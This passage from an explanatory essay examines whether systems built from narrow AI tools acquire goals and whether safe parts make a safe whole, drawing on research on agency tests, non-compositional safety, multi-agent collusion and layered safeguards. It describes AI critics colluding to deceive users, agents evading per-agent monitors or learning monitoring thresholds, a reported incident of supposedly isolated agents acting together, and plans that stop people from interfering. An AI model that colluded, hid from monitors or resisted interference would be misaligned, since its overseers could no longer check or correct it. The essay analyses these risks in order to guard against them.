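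- A replanning loop runs the same tools every six hours, reads reports of what has happened and amends the orders.
- A self-changing loop can also retrain or replace its tools and set itself new subgoals, such as keeping a second crossing open.

A fixed program could handle integration in both the pipeline and the replanning loop. The self-changing loop would probably need a general model to judge which changes to make, but that affects the loop's generality rather than its agency.

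### Changing what a strike does

If an agent selects its actions for their effects, changing the effects should change what it does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into an experiment. In its example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it tries to go right, it therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

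The experimenter then changes the rules of this small world, perhaps by putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. Heading to the right now succeeds only 30% of the time, so a mouse seeking cheese switches to heading left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

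To test whether the mouse seeks its position as an end or as a means, the experimenter next makes the cheese's arrival independent of where the mouse stands. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it sought that position only to get cheese.

In the staff example, suppose the enemy acquires pontoon bridges, so that destroying the river bridge delays the reserves by 1 hour instead of 10. With *w* at 3, the strike is now worth 3 − 6 = −3 hours, while cratering the road is still worth 21. The pipeline orders the strike anyway because its stored figure for the delay is still 10 hours, so by this test it is not an agent. But its developers would have entered a different figure if they had known about the pontoons, so the pipeline and its developers together pass the test.

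Kenton and colleagues reach the same split conclusion about a thermostat. If somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. They also count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer changes after training. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

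Feedback isn't enough to pass the test either, since a thermostat reads the temperature all day and still fails. If the replanning loop uses its reports only to update where units are, it will record that the reserves arrived early but keep ordering strikes on bridges, because its estimate of the delay from each strike is still 10 hours. A loop that also corrects that estimate after seeing what the strikes achieved will switch to cratering roads. It passes without any help from its developers, even though its diagram may be the same as the first loop's.

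A system that runs only once can still be an agent. If the pipeline's planning tool predicted the effect of each strike from a current model of the enemy's equipment, news of the pontoons would change its orders on the first run.

The self-changing loop passes if its revisions respond to results (a program that replaced its tools at random would not). Since the loop does some of the work that the developers did for the pipeline, it matters less whether we include the developers. The step that separates ends from means is more informative here. Experimenters could change the situation so that the second crossing can no longer help the brigade, and make sure the loop has this information. If the loop then drops the subgoal, the crossing was only a means. If it keeps finding new ways to protect the crossing as conditions change, it has acquired a goal that nobody gave it.

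Examining each tool separately can miss a goal that the whole system pursues. In a training arrangement called actor-critic, a critic predicts the reward from each action and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. Developers score the critic only on accuracy and the actor only on following the critic's predictions, yet the two together pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues find two agents when their model of the system includes the critic's predictions, and one when it includes only the action, its effect and the reward. Both descriptions are accurate. The staff would have this structure if the analysis tool predicted how long each plan would delay the enemy and the planning tool chose the plan with the highest prediction.

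Training can also introduce influences that a diagram doesn't show. One proposal for safer recommender systems was to reward them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of real clicks, so that they would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks, which already reflect how people react to recommendations. The recommender would still adapt to its influence on people. A planner scored on a model of the commander's approval could have the same problem if the model came from records of how the commander responded to earlier plans.

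The method mistakenly treats a person and a robot with the same objective as a single agent. In a composite system, it would likewise treat a commander and a replanning loop as one agent if they shared the objective of the earliest possible crossing, so the result wouldn't show whether the software had a goal apart from the commander's.

### How well a goal predicts the orders

A yes-or-no test can't express that one system is more of an agent than another. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a graded measure, which asks how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a particular goal. The observer builds a model in which better options for that goal are more likely. A single setting adjusts the model's competence from random choice to always picking the best option, and the observer uses whichever setting fits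 best. For a choice among *n* options, the score is the average of

ln *q* − ln(1/*n*),

where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the option the system chose.

If a mouse with two options heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model also gives that option a probability of 80%. The average of ln *q* is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always headed for the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score 0.

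Suppose the staff's software chooses each time between striking a crossing and cratering a road. The pipeline makes one such choice, so it can score at most 0.69. The replanning loop makes 16 in four days, and because scores add up over choices, it can score up to 11.1. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the measure as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. The loop's maximum is higher because more choices allow more evidence, which doesn't make it 16 times as much of an agent.

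The pipeline could also get the highest score available to it and still fail the causal test. As long as the stored figure of 10 hours is correct, its orders look just like an agent's, and the measure describes behaviour under the observed conditions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish real goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour.

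No system can score above zero for an outcome it can't affect. If the targeting tool prints a list that nobody reads, it scores zero for delaying the enemy, but it can score higher once somebody connects it to a launcher.

A low score can also mean that a goal is easy to achieve. In a small simulated grid, the best policy scored 37.8 for the reward its designers had set when the target was one square, but only 18.9 when the target was four squares. More kinds of behaviour reach a larger target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a system was trying to. When the observer instead searched for the best-fitting goal, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The policies always headed for the nearest target squares, so they looked as if they were aiming only for those. Similarly, the replanning loop might seem to have a narrower goal than "be across by Friday" if it always used the same crossing.

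The choice of which outcome to test for matters most for the self-changing loop. If the loop had abandoned Friday's crossing to stockpile fuel, an observer who tested only for the crossing might find a low score and conclude that the loop had no goal. But an observer can also make any program without randomness look perfectly goal-directed by supposing that its goal was to print whatever it printed.

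According to one theorem, a system that can affect next week only through tomorrow must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for its goal about next week. Observers of the self-changing loop could therefore notice that it was working towards something without waiting a month. They couldn't tell from the score whether tomorrow's fuel stock was a means or an end, and would need the causal experiment to find out.

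*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of this kind can be objective, partly because goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. Similarly, an observer can't distinguish the goal "be across by Friday" from "be across by Friday with the fewest trucks lost" if the same plan is best for both.

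Their other main reason concerns systems that react to one another. When two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice depends on a guess about the other's reasoning, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Such cases are common in war, because the enemy adapts to the staff's orders. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system.

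This seems right about the choice of model, and both of the other papers acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the observer includes. The answers still aren't arbitrary, because whether the loop stops bombing bridges after the enemy gets pontoons is a matter of fact. An observer who can intervene can also reduce the problem of choosing a level of detail, for example by offering the system two plans with the same Friday arrival but different truck losses.

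### Whether three tools can share one goal

Drexler accepts that each service in his model could be a rational agent, but denies that a system of rational agents must maximise a utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences are complete and consistent, and meet two conditions about gambles, chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Drexler observes that even trivial agents can satisfy these conditions. The targeting tool could do so by always preferring the list with the higher score, and this wouldn't give it a goal beyond the list. The theorem also applies only to a single set of preferences that meets the conditions, and a group may not have one.

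Suppose three of the staff's tools score three plans in hours of friendly delay, where higher is better. The analysis tool scores plans by the value of knowing where the enemy's reserves will go, which is greatest if the staff waits and watches. Destroying the bridge helps a little because it leaves fewer routes to watch.

| Plan | Targeting | Logistics | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: destroy the bridge now | 10*w* | −6 | 1 |
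| B: crater the road | 7*w* | 0 | 0 |
| C: wait and watch | 0 | −2 | 5 |

Targeting ranks the plans A, B, C. Logistics ranks them B, C, A, and analysis ranks them C, A, B. Each tool's ranking is consistent. But if the tools vote on each pair, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, because it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

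One reply is that a working staff has to issue an order. If it changed plans whenever a majority favoured a change, and each change took an hour of briefing, it would be back at plan A after three hours, having accomplished nothing. Somebody has to add a rule that breaks the cycle, and that rule then acts as the system's goal.

This depends on the rule. The simplest rule fixes the order of voting. If the tools vote on A against B and then on the winner against C, they choose C. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B. A fixed order always produces a decision, but it doesn't give the staff a consistent ranking. The staff that starts with A against B chooses C when all three plans are available. If bad weather grounds the aircraft and removes A, the same staff chooses B over C, although nothing about B or C has changed. No utility function over the three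 plans fits both choices.

A rule that adds up the scores does supply a utility function. With *w* at 1, the totals are 5 for A, 7 for B and 3 for C, so the staff chooses B. With *w* at 3, the totals are 25, 21 and 3, so the staff chooses A. Removing a losing plan never changes the choice. The price rule for the six trucks had the same property, since it found the division with the highest total.

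Drexler is right that a system of rational agents need not maximise any utility function, but some such systems do, and designers have a good reason to build them. Adding the tools' scores allows a large loss in supply to outweigh a small gain in targeting, whereas voting ignores the size of each. The more designers improve coordination in this way, the more the composite system will behave as if it had one goal, though that goal may cover only the choice among three plans for one river crossing.

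The voting staff might be an agent in the causal sense even without a utility function, because news of the pontoons would change the tools' rankings and could change the result of the vote. Kenton and colleagues assume in their formal method that every agent maximises expected utility, so the method isn't guaranteed to classify such a staff correctly.

### Judgements that most of the tools reject

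This question arose for organisations long before it arose for software. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent represents how things are, has motivations about how they should be, and can act when the two don't match. They illustrate this with a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright, so the standard doesn't require consciousness or anything like human intelligence.

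A group that meets the standard can hold judgements that most of its members reject. Suppose three forecasting programs each answer two questions about Thursday, and the brigade should cross only if both answers are yes:

| | Will the bridge be standing? | Will the far road be clear? | Should the brigade cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Program 3 | No | Yes | No |
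| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's three answers contradict one another. List and Pettit showed that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can guarantee consistent answers if it accepts any consistent views from the members, treats the members equally and settles every question in the same way from their answers to that question alone. To guarantee consistency, a group has to give up one of these conditions. For example, it might vote only on the bridge and the road and derive the third answer from the results. The staff would then conclude that the brigade should cross, although two of the three programs returned the opposite answer.

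A short script can make the system hold a judgement that most of its tools reject. It only has to count the votes on the two premises, derive the conclusion and write all three answers into the shared record. Such a judgement is therefore not a sign of general intelligence, or even of a goal. List and Pettit's other conditions are more demanding, but the replanning loop seems to meet them. It has a shared picture of the river, an order to be across by Friday, and the ability to issue new orders when the crossing falls behind. Their standard is still easier to pass than the causal test, because a loop that never corrected its estimate of what a strike achieves would meet these conditions but fail that test.

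The rule that keeps the shared record consistent is a place to look for goals that belong to the system as a whole. It can commit the staff to a conclusion that doesn't appear in most of the tools' outputs, so testing each tool separately won't reveal that conclusion.

### Putting a predictor in a loop

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a highly intelligent system called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available observations, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system is supposed to explain the world without acting in it, and its designers would give it no lasting goals of its own. It would be general but not an agent, much like Karnofsky's tool-AGI.

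Bengio and colleagues accept that such a predictor could become part of an agent if someone repeatedly asked it which action would best achieve a goal and carried out the answers. Suppose it gives the brigade a 55% chance of being across by Friday if the staff destroys the bridge, and a 70% chance if the staff craters the road. A few lines of code could compare the two numbers, order the road strike and ask again six hours later. If the enemy brought up bulldozers that could fill a crater within an hour, the estimate for the road strike might fall to 50%. The code would then order the staff to destroy the bridge instead, so the loop would pass the causal test even though the predictor was doing the same work as before.

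This is the same step that turns Barak's forklift into part of an agent. Scientist AI also proposes keeping goals out of the predictor itself. That would be valuable even inside a loop, because the system's only goal would then be the one somebody wrote into the code. But the loop could still do harm, because a search for plans that reliably work may favour plans that stop people from interfering, whoever wrote the goal.

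### Goals that end on Friday

Agency comes in degrees. A composite system has more of it the more it corrects its estimates of what its actions do, the more of the world it affects, and the more of itself it revises. But a system can do all three to a high degree and still have a narrow goal. For example, a replanning loop could be extremely good at getting one brigade across one river and have no goal beyond that crossing.

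Drexler argues that stronger optimisation can make a system safer when its objective is limited in space, time and scope. Effects outside those limits add nothing to the score, and if the objective also penalises resource use and side effects, a better optimiser will avoid more of both. He compares this to vehicle design, where optimising a car for racing leaves it unable to carry a load of passengers.

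An open-ended goal gives the loop a reason to acquire resources. Suppose that capturing a fuel depot would take the staff 3 hours now and save 1 hour on every later crossing. If the loop's goal is one crossing by Friday, capturing the depot is a net loss of 2 hours, and a more capable loop would only leave the depot alone more reliably. If the goal is to keep the army moving indefinitely, capturing the depot breaks even after three crossings and yields a net saving from the fourth.

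A deadline doesn't prevent harm that matters only after it passes, though. If the town will need the bridge next month, destroying it won't lower the Friday loop's score unless someone has included the town's loss in the scoring. Drexler's argument relies on people listing the side effects that matter, and they may overlook some, just as they may overlook a dependence between two tools.

The self-changing loop has no reason to remove its deadline if only the Friday crossing counts, but its developers could unintentionally give it a reason. If they ran many versions through 50 operations and kept those with the best overall record, they would tend to keep the ones that captured depots. Drexler conceded that coupled services might unintentionally come to act like an agent, but he calls tendencies like this tropisms, after plants' growth towards light, and denies that they amount to an agent's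 will. The causal test is more likely to count the loop as an agent if it includes the developers' selection, because they would have kept different versions if depots hadn't helped. Developers can therefore give the loop an open-ended goal by judging it over many operations, even if every order it receives expires on a Friday.

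## Whether safe components make a safe whole

Suppose one tool can produce only the output *a*, another can produce only *b*, and a harmful result requires both. Neither tool can cause the harm alone, so each passes a safety test when tested separately. Once somebody connects them, they can produce both outputs and cause the harm. Separate tests therefore can't guarantee that a combination is safe, even if neither tool is intelligent, faulty or goal-directed.

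At the river, *a* could be an order to strike the bridge at 10 a.m. on Thursday, and *b* a timetable that puts a fuel convoy on the bridge at the same time. If testers run the targeting tool without convoys and the logistics tool without strikes, the strike hits an empty bridge and the convoy crosses safely. Both tools would therefore pass a test for danger to the staff's own troops.

### Joint preconditions

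*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) states the example formally. In its model, a system has a set of capabilities and rules for which capabilities unlock others. The proof uses only three capabilities and one rule, under which two harmless capabilities together unlock a forbidden one. Spera concedes the idea is old. Computer security researchers, for instance, have studied for decades how attackers combine minor permissions to gain a powerful one.

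In the formal version, testing each tool separately is enough if every output needs only one earlier output, because two connected tools can then reach only what one or the other could reach alone. The problem comes from joint preconditions, where an output needs several earlier outputs together, and these seem to be common. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 records of AI agents using several tools. Most joint preconditions are harmless, such as needing both a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary, so the figure doesn't measure danger. The records came from only two benchmarks, one team labelled them, and a provisional patent covers the safety check that the paper recommends.

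To run the check, a program lists everything the tools can produce, adds whatever those outputs make possible in combination, and repeats the second step until nothing new appears. It then searches the list for forbidden outcomes. This is fast even with many rules, but it can find the danger to the convoy only if somebody has recorded what happens when a strike and a convoy reach the same bridge at the same time.

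In Spera's model, removing a tool can never make a safe system unsafe, because rules can only add outcomes, not prevent them. Real systems don't always work this way. If the staff removed a program that compared strikes with convoy routes, for example, the danger would increase.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a stronger result, that approving components individually can't always allow every safe combination and exclude every dangerous one. In an example with two senders and two receivers, sender 1 transmits the number 1 and sender 2 transmits the number 2. Receiver 1 does something dangerous if it receives a 1, receiver 2 does so if it receives a 2, and otherwise they do nothing. All four components are safe alone. Sender 1 is also safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 with receiver 1, so a list that allows every safe pair has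 to approve all four. But that list also allows sender 1 with receiver 1, which is dangerous.

Any such list must therefore allow some dangerous pairs or forbid some safe ones. A cautious regulator could choose to forbid too much, for example by approving no receivers.

Testing the whole system at once avoids this difficulty but can take far more work. Franco and Gershenson prove that a program can always determine whether a system is safe if its memory, its messages and the running time of its tools have fixed limits. However, the number of possible states multiplies with each component. If four tools can each be in 1,000 states, separate tests have to cover 4,000 states, while the assembled system has up to 1,000⁴, or a trillion. Franco and Gershenson also show that, if a widely held conjecture about computation is true, no method is fast for every system. But they built their hardest cases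 for the proof, and loosely coupled tools should be much easier to test.

Monitoring each agent separately has a similar weakness. Two agents can jointly carry out a forbidden computation even though neither agent's part is forbidden. Even an error-free monitor with access to only one part would let it through. A single monitor with access to both agents would have the information needed to detect the computation, but agents from different companies may not share a monitor.

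### Accidents in which no component fails

Engineers reached much the same conclusion by studying accidents. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system and that reliable components don't guarantee it. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, most likely because its software shut down the engines while the craft was still above the ground. Engineers expected sensors in the landing legs to produce a brief signal when the legs unfolded, but the software was written to treat that signal as a touchdown. Both the legs and the software met their specifications.

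The flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved many narrow trading programs and no agent in charge of them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. An investment company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a US share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price, so its target rose when trading increased.

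High-frequency trading programs bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This reselling increased trading volume without bringing in new buyers. The selling program responded only to volume, so it sold faster. The contracts lost more than 5% of their value in under five minutes.

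An automatic five-second pause at the futures exchange helped stop the fall, and prices then began to recover. In the market for individual shares, however, automatic pauses did harm. Many firms had set their own programs to stop trading when prices moved unusually fast. This protected each firm, but it left so few buyers that some shares sold for a penny. (The futures exchange disputed how much the selling program mattered, and US prosecutors later charged a British trader over fake orders he had placed that day.)

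### Contracts between components

Engineers do build safe systems out of parts that they check separately. One way to do this is to give each component a contract, under which it guarantees certain outputs as long as its inputs meet stated conditions. Spera cites work on this approach by the computer scientist Cliff Jones from as early as 1983. The staff could use contracts like these:

| Component | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
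|---|---|---|
| Logistics tool | Each crossing it uses will stand until the convoy is over | The timetable lists every crossing and when the convoy needs it |
| Shared record | The timetable is complete | Every listed crossing has protected status before strike orders go out |
| Targeting tool | The record of protected crossings is complete and current | No strike order names a protected crossing |

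The timetable is complete, which satisfies the shared record's assumption. The record satisfies the targeting tool's assumption, and the targeting tool's guarantee protects the crossings that logistics needs. The staff therefore don't have to test every combination of targets and timetables to rule out a strike order against a bridge that a convoy needs. They could also replace the targeting tool with any other that met the same contract.

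Contracts also solve the problem of the senders and receivers. Receiver 1's contract would assume that it never receives a 1, so engineers could connect it to sender 2 but not to sender 1. A list of approved components wouldn't be enough, because the engineers would have to approve each connection.

The tools' contracts are circular, because each tool's assumptions depend partly on the others' guarantees. If two tools each guarantee good behaviour only while the other behaves well, both can behave badly without breaking their contracts. Engineers prevent this by requiring each component to meet its guarantee at the next step if its assumptions have held at every step so far. If the system starts in a safe state, no component can be the first to break its guarantee, so none ever does.

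This is the best reply to the two-tool example, but it requires complete descriptions of the interfaces and knowledge of how the components interact. The Mars lander's software treated a touchdown signal as proof of touchdown, but the legs also produced that signal when they unfolded. Comparing the descriptions of the software and the legs would have revealed the mismatch, but only if the description of the legs mentioned the signal on unfolding. At the river, a strike on a dam upstream could flood the bridge without breaking the targeting tool's contract, because a dam is not a crossing. The trading programs in the flash crash belonged to rival firms and had no such contracts with one another.

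Narrow tools are much better suited to contracts than general agents. Engineers can fully describe the output of a tool that only ranks a fixed set of targets. An agent that can write and run any program is far harder to describe. Franco and Gershenson prove that, without limits on memory and time, no algorithm can determine for every such agent whether it will ever run a dangerous program. Engineers can still restrict the agent's outputs. If a general model orchestrates the staff's tools but can issue only orders from a fixed list, a short program can reject any order to strike a protected crossing.

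### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Further problems arise when the components are agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination means agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Two routing agents on the same staff might each hold back a convoy at a narrow road so that the other could go first, and neither convoy would move. Conflict means agents with different goals fail to cooperate. If agents working for two allied brigades both need the only ferry on Thursday morning, making each agent more faithful to its own brigade won't resolve the conflict. Hammond and colleagues stress this point because so much safety research concerns how well a single system serves its user.

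Collusion means that agents cooperate when people want them to compete. For example, the agents of two fuel suppliers might both keep their prices high. Collusion can also undermine safety if one agent is supposed to check another's work.

The classification is a poorer fit for tools that have no goals. The clash over the bridge looks like miscoordination, but the shared goal belongs to the staff, not to their tools. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that some risks come from incompetence or vulnerability, regardless of what the agents are trying to achieve. They also describe conditions that make failures more likely, such as private information and networks in which a small change to one agent can dramatically alter the behaviour of the whole group. They criticise developers for testing AI systems in isolation when those systems will soon interact, and recommend testing groups of agents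 as well.

### How fragile collusion is

Drexler relies on AI systems to check one another, so that people can use highly intelligent question-answering systems even if they can't trust any one of them. A common objection is that such systems would collude to deceive their users. Drexler replies that collusion is fragile and that designers can easily disrupt it by choosing the right conditions:

| Conditions that help collusion | Conditions that disrupt it |
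|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many systems |
| It works even if some don't take part | It fails unless all of them take part |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different histories or opposing goals |
| Decisions repeat and everyone can observe them | Each decision happens once and most are hidden |
| All the systems know that these conditions hold | They lack common knowledge of much of their situation |

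He argues that designers have good reasons to choose the conditions in the right-hand column anyway. Using several different systems to propose answers improves quality, and any one of several different critics could expose a deception. Developers can use fixed copies that don't remember earlier problems, and can give each copy only the information its task requires.

Suppose each of ten critics has a 50% chance of going along with a deception by staying silent. If their choices are independent, all ten stay silent about once in 1,000 cases. If they are identical copies that receive the same information and always respond alike, all ten stay silent half the time. As with voting, copies of one model therefore add almost no protection.

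Integration makes some of Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion difficult to meet. Collusion is easier when a shared picture lets every component observe what the others have done, and when replanning turns single decisions into a long series. The staff could still keep its critics separate by showing each one a single plan at a time, with no memory of earlier plans. But the same limits would make the components that maintain the picture and revise the plan less effective.

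Even narrow programs can collude under some conditions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by observing the market, without communicating directly. This is consistent with Drexler's list, since prices are visible and the decisions repeat. It also shows that separating programs isn't enough to prevent collusion if they can all see the results of each other's actions.

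In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated and acted together, which Imas and colleagues cite as a breakdown in alignment. These were general agents, so the incident is weak evidence about narrow tools, most of which couldn't start a conversation. It does show that having many agents doesn't by itself prevent joint action, at least when the agents are similar, as these probably were, and not all of them have to take part.

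Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in 2024 that people can misuse combinations of models that seem safe individually. Drexler's conditions offer little protection against this kind of misuse, or against accidents like the flash crash, because both can happen without the systems colluding against their users.

### Safeguards for networks of agents

Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, describe four layers of safeguards for large networks of agents. They expect individual measures to fail sometimes, so they want several layers whose failures are largely unrelated.

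The first layer is an insulated market in which agents trade services. The market would have only limited, monitored connections to the internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, and people would approve outputs before they affected the outside world. Every agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner and a registered role that limited what it could do. Before taking on a high-risk task, an agent would pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

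Barriers inside the market come closest to addressing the two-tool problem. For example, an agent that runs code could call one that provides access to data only through a monitored gateway, which puts a check at the point where *a* and *b* would combine.

The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, which must resist attacks, run inside its own restricted environment and stop when an authorised person tells it to. The system also has to track any work an agent passes to others, so that it can stop those tasks too.

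Monitoring, the third layer, covers the whole network. Automated systems would watch for sudden jumps in ability and for groups of agents becoming unusually closely connected, and independent human overseers could investigate and intervene. Tomašev and colleagues want some thresholds to be secret and to change over time, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

The fourth layer is regulation from outside the market. It includes legal liability for harm that agents cause together, common safety standards, insurance premiums that rise with risk, limits on how much power a group of agents can acquire, and international agreements.

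The layers could still fail together. If there were too much work, people couldn't check outputs properly. Safer agents may also be slower and more expensive, so they could lose customers to less careful competitors. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let certified agents charge more, but admit that the costs and risks of complex tasks are often hard to estimate in advance. They also warn that anyone who took control of the market's central infrastructure, including a group of agents, might disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons.

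Tomašev and colleagues report no tests of the framework and say that many of its measures are not yet fully developed in practice. Some are already in use elsewhere. Stock exchanges use automatic pauses, and the one at the futures exchange in 2010 seems to have worked. Developers routinely train individual models on human preferences and simulate attacks on them before release. Insurance and corporate liability are long-established ways of managing human organisations. But success in those settings doesn't show that the same measures would work in a market of AI agents, or that they would fail independently of one another.

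The staff at the river would need only a few of these safeguards, because its tools don't own money or bargain with one another. The most useful would probably be a monitored gateway for orders, a reliable log and a way to halt the system. Engineers would also have to test the halt on the assembled system, because stopping every tool at 10 a.m. on Thursday could leave half the convoy on the bridge.
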